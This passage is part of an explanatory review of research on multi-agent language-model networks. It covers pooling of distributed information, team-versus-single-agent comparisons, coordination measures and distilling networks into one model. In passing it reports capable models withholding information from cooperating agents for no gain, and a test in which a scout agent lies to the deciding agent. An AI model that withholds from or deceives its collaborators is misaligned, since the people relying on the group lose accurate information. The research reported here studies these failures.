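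The standard definition also assumes that agents reason perfectly about what they know. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi, 2026) drops part of that assumption. One of its examples, adapted from earlier work, can be illustrated with a fire alarm. Bob always hears the alarm when there is a fire, but when he hears nothing, he doesn't conclude that there is no fire. Carol has no information about the fire, but she reasons perfectly. If Bob tells her everything he knows and doesn't know, she can work out that there is no fire and tell him. The usual method, which keeps only the situations that neither agent can rule out, would miss this because neither can rule out a fire before they talk. Crescenzi also finds groups in which no single member can draw every conclusion, even after hearing what everyone else originally knew, so two members have to exchange their conclusions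 as well.

This means that adding up what agents have already worked out can underestimate what they could learn together. Distributed knowledge is still an upper limit, because in Halpern and Moses's account the alarm's silence is part of Bob's view whether or not he draws the right conclusion from it.

All of Galimullin and Kuijer's definitions require only that a successful exchange be possible. Actual agents have to find one, usually without knowing which of their facts the others lack.

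### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have studied this problem in people since the 1980s with hidden-profile tasks. Every member of a group receives some facts that favour a wrong answer, plus some that nobody else has. The members can find the right answer only by combining those private facts, but they don't know that their information differs.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies. East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway. All four agents know this much, and it makes North Hill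 look like the worst choice.

One agent also knows that the river's surface is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream will release water in a minute. A third knows that a supply truck was heading to the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. No single fact rules out a destination. But the first two imply that the bridge is about to flood, and the other two imply that fire has cut off the route through the tunnel, so the agents should choose North Hill.

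Li and colleagues designed three of the tasks by hand, adapted five from studies of people, and selected 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 had written. They selected a task only if GPT-4.1 agents were correct at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. They measured both accuracies before any discussion, so the selection did not favour tasks on which discussion fails. However, the shared facts are misleading by design, so the results do not show how often agents fail to pool information in ordinary work.

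Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, mostly in groups of four. After discussion, agents that each started with only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, still 31 points below its score with full information. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap was 75 points. Discussion made almost no difference to GPT-5 Nano.

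People find these tasks difficult too. On the three tasks designed by hand, people scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while those given all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. They did better than people when given all the facts, but worse when they had to combine them through discussion.

Larger groups seemed to do worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three but only 0.6 points in groups of seven. Li and colleagues had just five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six improved more than groups of five, so this is weak evidence of a steady decline. It is still a reason to doubt that adding agents alone will help.

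### Why the groups fail

A group could fail because its members don't mention their private facts or because they can't combine the facts once they hear them. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
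| Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then weighed the evidence before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contained everything it knew | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models almost always got the answer right when they had all the facts, so the main problem is that agents leave out facts the others need. Less successful agents tended to agree before sharing their private facts, while agents on the best models noticed when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

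The two-stage procedure in the third row neither requires agents to reveal everything nor tells them that their information differs. The improvement is large, but the 18-task comparison probably exaggerates how much the procedure would help in general, because the starting scores are surprisingly low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full set of 65 tasks after ordinary discussion.

Simple instructions helped less. On the three hand-designed tasks, GPT-4.1 agents reached 36.7% accuracy when the prompt told them that their information differed and 46.7% when it told them to share all of it. Asking one of the four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse after 20 rounds than after 15.

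The agents on OpenAI's message board shared a lot without being told to, but they knew that others had been working separately and might have found something useful. Agents in hidden-profile tasks don't get that clue, so the tasks are a harsh test of whether agents pool what they know.

### Are newer models better at it?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test on the company's own models. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying property, then voted. Each model was tested over 400 episodes. In groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time. In groups using the other models, it did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

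The lower scores are about as bad as guessing. If four agents each tossed a coin, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time. A group can do worse than guessing because the facts its members share favor the worse option.

Anthropic concludes that performance improves with model intelligence but has not yet reached its ceiling. But Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy with full information reliably predicted how well it would do in a group. For instance, several versions of GPT-5 were no better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Both findings can be true if pooling information depends on habits, such as asking for missing facts and standing by unpopular ones, that only some training methods instil.

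Mythos 5's lead of almost 50 points over the next-best model shows that language-model agents need not pool information poorly, but one model so far ahead of the others is weaker evidence of a steady trend. The two tests also used different tasks and scoring, so Mythos 5's 85% cannot be compared directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 67.1%. Still, it would be a mistake to treat HiddenBench's 30.1% as typical of the strongest current models.

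Agents must trust one another to pool what they know better, but then one that is wrong or lying can mislead the others. In another test, Anthropic had an agent make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents need to judge which colleagues to believe because, as Anthropic points out, making them more trusting across the board would help with hidden profiles but make this problem worse, and making them more sceptical would do the reverse.

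### Steering the discussion

Developers can also improve pooling without changing the model. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that decides who speaks next and what to ask of them. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to estimate how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. It also tracks how long the discussion has run.

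The controller, which never answers the question itself, then picks one of four requests. It can ask the agent whose opinion differs most from the group's to challenge the leading answer or to explain a disagreement. It can also ask the agent that has spoken least to give a new piece of evidence or to contribute its facts.

On HiddenBench, the best version of Consilience averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% for discussions in which the agents spoke in a fixed order. That version chose its requests using simple thresholds, but Babu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to choose them. After training on five tasks, the network scored 73% on the other 60, so what it learned also applied to new tasks. The gain was much smaller on a second set of tasks, about travel planning, where the best version of Consilience scored 67% and ordinary discussion scored 50%.

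Babu and colleagues removed each type of request in turn, and accuracy fell most when they removed the one that invites quiet agents to contribute. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the main difficulty is getting private facts into the discussion.

Consilience also simulates the next step of the discussion under each possible request and replaces the controller's choice if it is too far behind the best alternative. Babu and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee about how often the controller's choice will be close enough to the best one in a given round. The guarantee relies on the controller's own measure of progress and does not cover whether the group's final answer is correct. The accuracy gain does not seem to depend on this check, since the threshold version averaged 84% without it, across a slightly larger set of 15 models.

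Groups using Consilience even scored 13 points higher on average than agents that had all the evidence but answered in a single pass, without discussion. Babu and colleagues suggest that agents integrate evidence better when it arrives in stages. But the groups also had many more opportunities to reason, so the result does not show that splitting up information is useful in itself.

### What an outsider could learn

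Someone who obtains every agent's context can give all of it to a single agent and ask the question, without relying on the agents to mention the right facts to each other. In HiddenBench, accuracy was 30.1% when the information was spread across a group of agents and 80.7% when a single agent had all of it. An outsider can therefore make better use of the network's information than the network does, even if they have no information that its agents lack.

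This advantage depends on the outsider having a capable model. In Babu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 95.4% when it had all the evidence, but the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B scored only 26.7%. The advantage also depends on how much there is to read. The evacuation task has eleven short facts, which fit easily into one context, but a thousand agents with a million tokens each would have a billion tokens. An outsider might have to divide them among several agents, which would then face the same problem of deciding what to tell one another.

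Better discussion reduces the outsider's advantage, because a network whose agents share information well can already use most of what they know. If they share it poorly, the network's answers don't reliably show what someone could learn from its records. For example, an owner might ask the network about a trade secret, find that it can't answer, and wrongly conclude that someone who stole the agents' contexts couldn't work it out.

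## Does a network do more than one agent with the same resources?

A network that succeeds where one agent failed may have had more attempts. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a bug each time it tries. If ten agents each try once without communicating, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. One agent that starts afresh ten times has the same chance, so the ten agents have no joint capability.

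If a single agent can match a network by using more tokens, someone who already has the model can copy what the network does just by paying for more computation. Otherwise, they also need whatever the network adds. A fair test gives the single agent and the network the same number of tokens, the same tools and the same information.

### When one agent can see everything

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that dividing the work cannot help in principle if one agent can see all the information. Suppose the members of a team turn a text into messages, and a final agent answers from the messages alone. A single agent with the text could write the same messages and answer from them in the same way, so it would be right just as often. It might do better, because the text may contain clues that the messages leave out. Messages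 made from a text cannot carry more information about the answer than the text does, a principle information theorists call the data processing inequality.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes the best possible use of the text. Actual models often miss relevant passages in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team whose members filter or check the material may then do better. The argument also doesn't account for how much computation it takes to reach a conclusion, and neither does Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge.

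Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, giving each side the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, teams that debated 38.0%, and teams that worked through a plan in sequence 37.6%. With only 100 tokens, debating teams led the single agent 37.0% to 29.0%, but the models barely reason at all with so few. At every higher token limit, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

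### A search for software flaws

Anthropic found a much larger difference when it looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It started 45 agents on Claude Mythos Preview, gave each its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and set up a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents on the same model work independently, each on an assigned section of code.

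The network found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the network used about four times as many tokens. The network could also search anywhere, whereas Anthropic had pointed the independent agents at each project's core code. About half of the flaws the network found were outside that code.

| Search | Flaws | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
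| Network, core code only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |
| Independent agents, core code | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The network's advantage is thirteenfold in raw totals, about threefold per token, and about one and a half times per token when only the core code is counted. Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable on that last measure. The independent agents' rate is based on only 21 flaws, so chance could easily have moved it by a fifth in either direction. The network's 27 million tokens include those it spent on other code, so its rate of 4.9 probably understates how efficiently it searched the core. The network may have a modest advantage, but the experiment does not establish one.

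Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The network found 254 others, but many were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look, so they are weak evidence that the network could find things the independent agents could not. The network also missed 9 of the 21 flaws the independent agents found.

The network's agents all started with the same prompt, but they built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. Anthropic expects this kind of specialisation to beat uncoordinated searching in future. However, it did not measure how much the tools or the specialisation contributed, or run a single agent with 27 million tokens and the same freedom to search. The network's advantage may have come mainly from being able to choose where to look, which a single agent could also do.

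Searching for flaws also suits a network because one agent's failure to spot a bug does not spoil another agent's work. Anthropic tried a task in which agents depend more on each other's work, asking networks of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Networks of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few made it into the game because they often conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

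### The 45% rule

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In centralised teams, an agent called an orchestrator divided the work among the others and assembled their results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of working.

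All the systems had the same prompts and tools and, on average, the same number of reasoning tokens.

| Task | Single agent's accuracy | Best team's accuracy | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
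| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by −0.3%. Financial analysis gained the most because the work could be divided, with one agent reading regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

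Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a system's accuracy from its number of agents, the single agent's accuracy on the same task, and other measurements. In this equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is how many standard deviations the single agent's accuracy is above average. The effect reaches zero when P is about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to an accuracy of about 45%. They expect a team to help below that accuracy and do harm above it.

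The crossing could be well above or below 45%, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The −0.236 is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities between results on the same benchmark. A single agent's accuracy still significantly predicts a team's accuracy, but that could just mean that some tasks are easier for both.

The rule's prediction of whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent was correct in 15 of 16 cases. Each case paired a model with either the software or the command-line benchmark. In the published version, Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. They used at most nine agents, so the rule is weak evidence about networks of 45 or 1,200. They also found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. If that continued,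 ten agents would need about 157 turns for a task that takes one agent seven, and on a fixed budget each agent would have little left for its own reasoning.

### Agents that serve customers

None of those six benchmarks includes a user. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers. In the multi-agent team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi set the team's token limit at four times an amount that was enough for three quarters of the single agent's conversations.

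The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed Yang and Shi's main technical checks, and tied in the other. The rule predicted that the team would do better in two of these comparisons, but the teams scored 12.0% and 19.3%, compared with 34.0% and 32.7% for the single agents. The rule was right in all ten cases where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, but always choosing one agent would also have been right in those cases.

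Much of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in the two cases where the rule had predicted a gain, one team matched the single agent but typically used 5.5 times as many tokens. The other team was still 10 points behind.

Yang and Shi also tested whether the extra planning was at fault by having a single agent plan and review each step in one context, under the team's token limit. In the case where the team had scored 12.0%, this agent scored 36.0%, about the same as the ordinary single agent. So planning did no harm there, and the team did worse either because the work was divided or because of how they had divided it. Their orchestrator could not see descriptions of the second agent's tools, and it often ordered actions that did not exist. Only 25% of its orders to change records went through exactly as issued. In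 a small trial, showing it the descriptions raised this to 72%, but they did not repeat the main experiment with that change.

These results are therefore strong evidence against this particular team and weaker evidence against teams in general. In one comparison, a tie became a 10-point gain for the team when a different model played the simulated customer. Still, teams could plausibly struggle here because customers reveal what they want a little at a time, so an orchestrator cannot divide the task in advance as it can with financial research.

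### Testing for coordination directly

Comparing scores shows whether a team does better than a single agent, but not whether the agents' behaviour is coordinated in a way that can't be seen in any one of them. Riedl (2025) uses information theory to measure this coordination in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

The method distinguishes three kinds of information a group's members can have about something. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) defines information as unique if only one member has it, redundant if several have it, and synergistic if it is available only from the members combined. In the split-key example, all the information about the key is synergistic, because neither share alone reveals anything about it. If both agents held a copy of the key, the information would be redundant.

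Riedl applies the idea to a group's behaviour over time. One of his tests measures how much the state of the whole group tells us about its next state, then subtracts how much each agent's current state tells us about the same thing. With V for the state of the group, X₁ to Xₙ for the states of its n agents, and I for the information that one quantity carries about another, the score is

I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)].

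Suppose two agents each show a 0 or a 1, and V records whether the two digits differ. If the agents change their digits at random but always keep them different or always keep them the same, V's current value perfectly predicts its next value, which is worth one bit. Neither agent's digit predicts anything, so the score is 1. If instead both agents always show the same unchanging digit and V is that digit, V's current value still perfectly predicts its next value, but so does each agent's digit, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. A positive score is therefore a sign of synergy, but a group with a lot of redundancy can score below zero even if it also has some synergy.

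Riedl used the test on a guessing game in which ten agents each choose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's choices and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the group overshoots. For example, if the total is 10 too low and all ten agents add 5, it becomes 40 too high. To settle on the target, some agents have to change their numbers while others hold back.

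He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had a persona with an occupation and personality, and in the third, they had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. After a correction for statistical bias, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions. This evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. Groups on three other large models gave similar results, while those on the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting.

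The instruction to think about others had the clearest effect. The choices of three agents reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in that condition. But they predicted it no better than the choices of the best pair among the three, so most of the coordination was within pairs. Groups in that condition also did not succeed significantly more often than the rest. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Riedl's explanation is that agents need to pursue the same goal while making different contributions to it.

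A positive score does not show that a group has a joint capability, and Riedl does not claim that his groups beat a single agent. A single agent that controlled the total could find a target between 1 and 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time. The groups need to coordinate only because the game splits control of the total among ten agents.

The test also has technical limits. Riedl used only one game, and one of his main measures looks only at pairs of agents. Riedl and Rosas add that researchers disagree about how to define redundancy, and that some of the conditions proposed for a definition are incompatible. They also say that a full breakdown is impractical for six or more variables. They argue that synergy is necessary for emergence, but that doesn't make it a measure of how useful the group is.

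### Which tasks need a network?

Some tasks need several agents only because no agent has all the information. In the backup example, neither agent could have found the problem alone, however many tokens it used. But if a single agent can have all the facts, it usually does better than the group, as in the hidden-profile tasks. The network has a joint capability only while something, such as privacy or separate ownership, keeps the facts apart. Even then, the agents have to be willing to share. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping others. Groups running OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups running the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

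Separate permissions have a similar effect. If one agent can approve invoices and another can make payments, paying an invoice properly takes both, though a single agent with both permissions could probably do it alone. Yang and Shi's team, in which only one agent could talk to the customer and only another could change the records, shows the drawback of dividing permissions when nothing requires it. Someone copying such a network would need its credentials more than its skills.

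When all the agents have the same information and permissions, the best evidence for a joint capability comes from tasks that they can explore in parallel. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams of agents did far better on financial tasks than single agents with roughly the same number of tokens. But one agent could run the same searches in turn if it had enough time and could keep track of the results, which becomes harder as the work grows. The 27 million tokens in Anthropic's search would not fit into a one-million-token context, so a single agent would have to keep restarting from its own notes. It would then closely resemble a network whose members work one after another.

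Parallel exploration is also less useful if the agents all explore the same thing. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of the game project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, it asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built either a program for rendering images or a compiler that could compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

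The case for a network is strongest when an experiment ends the run of the agent that performs it, as submitting work did in OpenAI's ExploitGym test. Only another agent can then learn from the result. The network provided another run and a way to pass a message to it, which a lone agent would have lacked even with more tokens. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached milestones that a lone agent probably could not have, but based this judgment on the agents' records rather than a controlled comparison.

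## Can a single model be trained to do what the network does?

The owner of a network can record the messages and intermediate results that pass between its agents, which outside users don't normally see. With those records, the owner can try to train one model to do the network's work alone, usually to cut costs. In *MAGDi*, Chen, Saha and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on discussions among three larger ones. The small model answered questions in 217 tokens on average, compared with 970 for the group.

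### Imitating a group of copies

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model to imitate a group made up of a person and copies of the model. They wanted to train AI on tasks too large for a person to demonstrate or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and whom it would serve badly, and gives each to a copy of the model. The person then combines the answers, and the model learns to predict the group's final answer from the original question alone. The improved model can answer harder subquestions, so a person working with copies of it forms a better group, and the cycle repeats. The method became known as iterated distillation and amplification.

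In one of the five test tasks, the model sees a table that gives the next item for each of 64 items, and must give the item reached after following the table for up to 63 steps. The task is easy to split. Six steps can be taken as three steps and then three more from the item reached, and a seventh can be added at the end. A group whose members can each take up to three steps can therefore take up to seven. Once the model has learned to take seven steps by itself, a group of its copies can take 15, and repeating the process extends this to 31 and then 63.

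In these experiments, a short program split the questions instead of a person. The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. They needed at most 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. On the table-following task, the model was always less accurate than the group it was imitating.

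The imitated group can become very large. If each question splits into three, ten rounds correspond to a tree with 3^10, or 59,049, questions at the bottom. The main objection to the method is that no member of such a group would follow the whole argument, so a student that sees only the question and the final answer may be unable to learn reasoning that was spread over thousands of members. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano writes that his approach might fail for a related reason, which is that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and yet impossible to split up safely.

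Christiano and colleagues point out that the student can solve a problem without following the group's steps. Training discards the division of labour, and the student may find a method that handles the problem as a whole and is perhaps more efficient than the group's. It also has to learn only one new layer at a time of splitting problems into parts.

This reply works only if a quicker method exists and the student is large enough to learn it. Suppose a million agents find the key to a cipher by each trying a different set of keys. If the cipher is sound, nobody can find the key without trying a large share of the possibilities, so no amount of training will teach a student to find it without that search. The 2018 experiments could not have exposed this limit because, as OpenAI explained when it announced them, all five tasks have direct solutions.

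Even when the student can learn the task, it will imitate the group imperfectly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the group also oversees the student as it changes, which gives the group a chance to catch errors in the imitation.

### Learning from a debate

Christiano and colleagues trained their model on questions and final answers. An owner who has records of the network's internal messages can also train a model on the reasoning between question and answer. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models.

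Luo, Jin and colleagues start with five agents on the same model, which solve a problem separately, then read one another's reasoning and revise their own for up to three rounds. A larger model compares the final answers with the known correct one, and only the reasoning traces of agents that answered correctly go into the training data. The researchers give priority to traces in which an agent made a mistake and corrected it after criticism, because a flawless solution would not teach the student how to recover from an error. The final collection has about 342,000 problems and two million traces.

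They tested three ways of training a student on this material. The simplest is to imitate the reasoning traces along with the answers, by minimising

L = −[ Σₜ log p(rₜ | r₁ … rₜ₋₁, x) + log p(y | r, x) ],

averaged over all the examples. Here x is the problem, r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the reasoning trace r, y is the correct answer, and p is the probability that the student gives to each piece of text when it has seen everything before it. The sum covers the reasoning and the last term covers the answer. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to L, while one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. Most of the pressure therefore falls on the steps the student would not have taken by itself.

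The next method is to train the student on varied solutions. For each problem, another model picks up to three correct solutions that use different approaches, and the student trains on all of them.

The last method rewards individual steps of reasoning. Luo, Jin and colleagues train a separate model to score these steps, with higher scores for those that fit the debate's consensus. The student then writes several solutions to the same problem, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. If four solutions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, training makes the last two more likely and the others less likely. This method uses the most computation. For a student with eight billion weights, it took eight graphics processors about 20 hours, whereas imitating the traces took one processor about six hours.

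On average, the training improved a single agent by 4.8% and left it only slightly behind the full debate. Gains averaged 4–6% (maximum 30%) on the kinds of task the student had trained on and 1–3% (maximum 7%) on unfamiliar ones. Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show that gains varied widely between students. In that test, the debaters ran on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and the students trained on GSM8K problems.

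| Student | Before training | Reasoning traces | Varied solutions | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 51.1% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |

Only step rewards helped every student, and they added less than two points for all except Gemma. Access to the reasoning still matters. When Luo, Jin and colleagues trained the same five students on GSM8K's correct answers alone, four got worse at the test.

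The debaters' model was also at least four times as large as any of the students, so some of the improvement may come from the bigger model rather than the debate. Training Qwen3-8B on a debate among five copies of itself is a better test of the debate's effect. In that case, step rewards raised its score from 88.17% to 88.42%, or by about three of the test's 1,319 questions, and the other two methods lowered it. There may have been little to learn, since a debate among copies often does no better than one agent using the same number of tokens.

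The student model's size also limits what it can learn. Increasing the number of debaters from five to ten or twenty helped Qwen3-8B slightly, but it didn't help Qwen3-0.6B and sometimes made it worse. Luo, Jin and colleagues suggest that the smallest model cannot absorb such long and varied reasoning. Replacing the scoring model with one 13 times as large changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 points, which hardly supports their conclusion that the scorer's size matters more than the student's.

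Larger students could apply what they learned to quite different tasks. After training only on school mathematics, Qwen3-8B wrote meeting summaries that overlapped more with the reference summaries, raising its score from 14.9 to 17.8 out of 100.

Luo, Jin and colleagues found the smallest gains on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that depend heavily on remembered facts. Training on the correct answers alone raised the five students' scores there by 5.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 points for step rewards. A debate can expose a mistake in reasoning, but it can't supply a fact that all the agents lack. Only agents with the right answer contribute traces, so such a fact never reaches the student, whereas an answer key includes it.

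In the main experiments, all the debaters have identical weights, no tools and no long-term memory, so they lack most of what distinguishes the agents in a working network. A smaller test used debaters built on five different models and improved two students by 0.5 to 2.7 points. *Meissa* (2026) goes further by training one medical model on records of tool use, debates among agents and simulated consultations, some as long as twelve actions. The model learns when to answer directly and when to take more steps first. It still needs the tools when it runs, because training teaches it when to call a tool and what to ask for, not what the tool will return.

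### Learning from several different models

*MAGDi* is older and its models are now obsolete, but it compares a student taught by a group with one taught by the group's best member. *AgentArk*'s main experiments lack this comparison. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 discuss reasoning problems for up to three rounds, stopping when they agreed. They recorded each discussion as a graph in which each point is one model's solution, marked right or wrong, and the arrows show which solutions each model had read. They then trained a student with seven billion weights on more and more of this record.

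| What the student learned from | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 46.2% |
| GPT-4's correct solutions | 52.3% |
| All three models' correct solutions from before the discussion | 53.8% |
| The same, plus correct solutions from during the discussion | 54.8% |
| The same, plus wrong solutions as examples to avoid | 55.5% |
| The same, plus the arrows | 56.9% |

The group scored 79.2% and GPT-4 alone scored 74.6%, so working as a group added 4.5 points. The group's student beat GPT-4's student by 4.6 points. In absolute terms, the whole benefit of the group therefore seems to have carried over, though the student was still 22 points behind because it was a much weaker model. Part of its gain could come from having more data, since three models produce more correct solutions than one and the discussion adds others.

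AI companies now combine models in a different way, by training a separate expert for each of several areas and then merging the experts into one student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes doing this for areas including mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most leading labs adopted some version of this method in 2026 because a model that learns one skill after another tends to lose the earlier ones. The experts are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model, so their value as teachers comes from their specialised training.

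The student writes an answer, and at every token an expert supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. If the student gives token v a probability p(v) and the expert gives it q(v), training tries to reduce

Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

with the sum taken over all the tokens in the vocabulary. This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and large when the student favours tokens that the expert considers unlikely.

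The student writes its own answers during training because it will make its own mistakes later. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that combines twelve experts, explains that a student trained only to copy its teachers' answers gets no guidance on the situations its own errors lead to. The problem is worse for agents. As Luo, Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agent distillation, an early wrong action changes what the agent sees next, and a collection of the teacher's error-free successes won't contain situations like the ones that follow.

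Merging experts differs from copying a network because the experts don't have to work together. Solar Open 2's developers send each prompt to one of the twelve experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two experts, one trained in reasoning and agent work and the other in helpfulness, safety and conversation, with the type of task determining which one teaches the student. A student trained this way learns the experts' individual skills, so it might replace a network that does well because one member is good at mathematics and another at code. But if the network does well because its members build on one another's findings, their separate answers contain no record of how they do that.

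The student can occasionally do better than the expert in a given area. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports this for tasks that involve acting in physical surroundings, where experts from other areas happened to be better at part of the work. With more narrowly trained experts, that gain disappeared.

The method also requires more access than many owners have. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), all the experts share the student's architecture and split text into tokens the same way, and an expert's guidance is harder to use when its most likely next tokens differ from the student's. A company whose agents run on rented Claude and GPT models can save the agents' messages, but it can't merge the models' weights or get the full set of probabilities at every token. Even with full access, the developer has to decide how to resolve conflicts between experts. *A Formula-Driven Survey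 and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists this among the method's open choices and notes that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers.

### Replacing the network without any training

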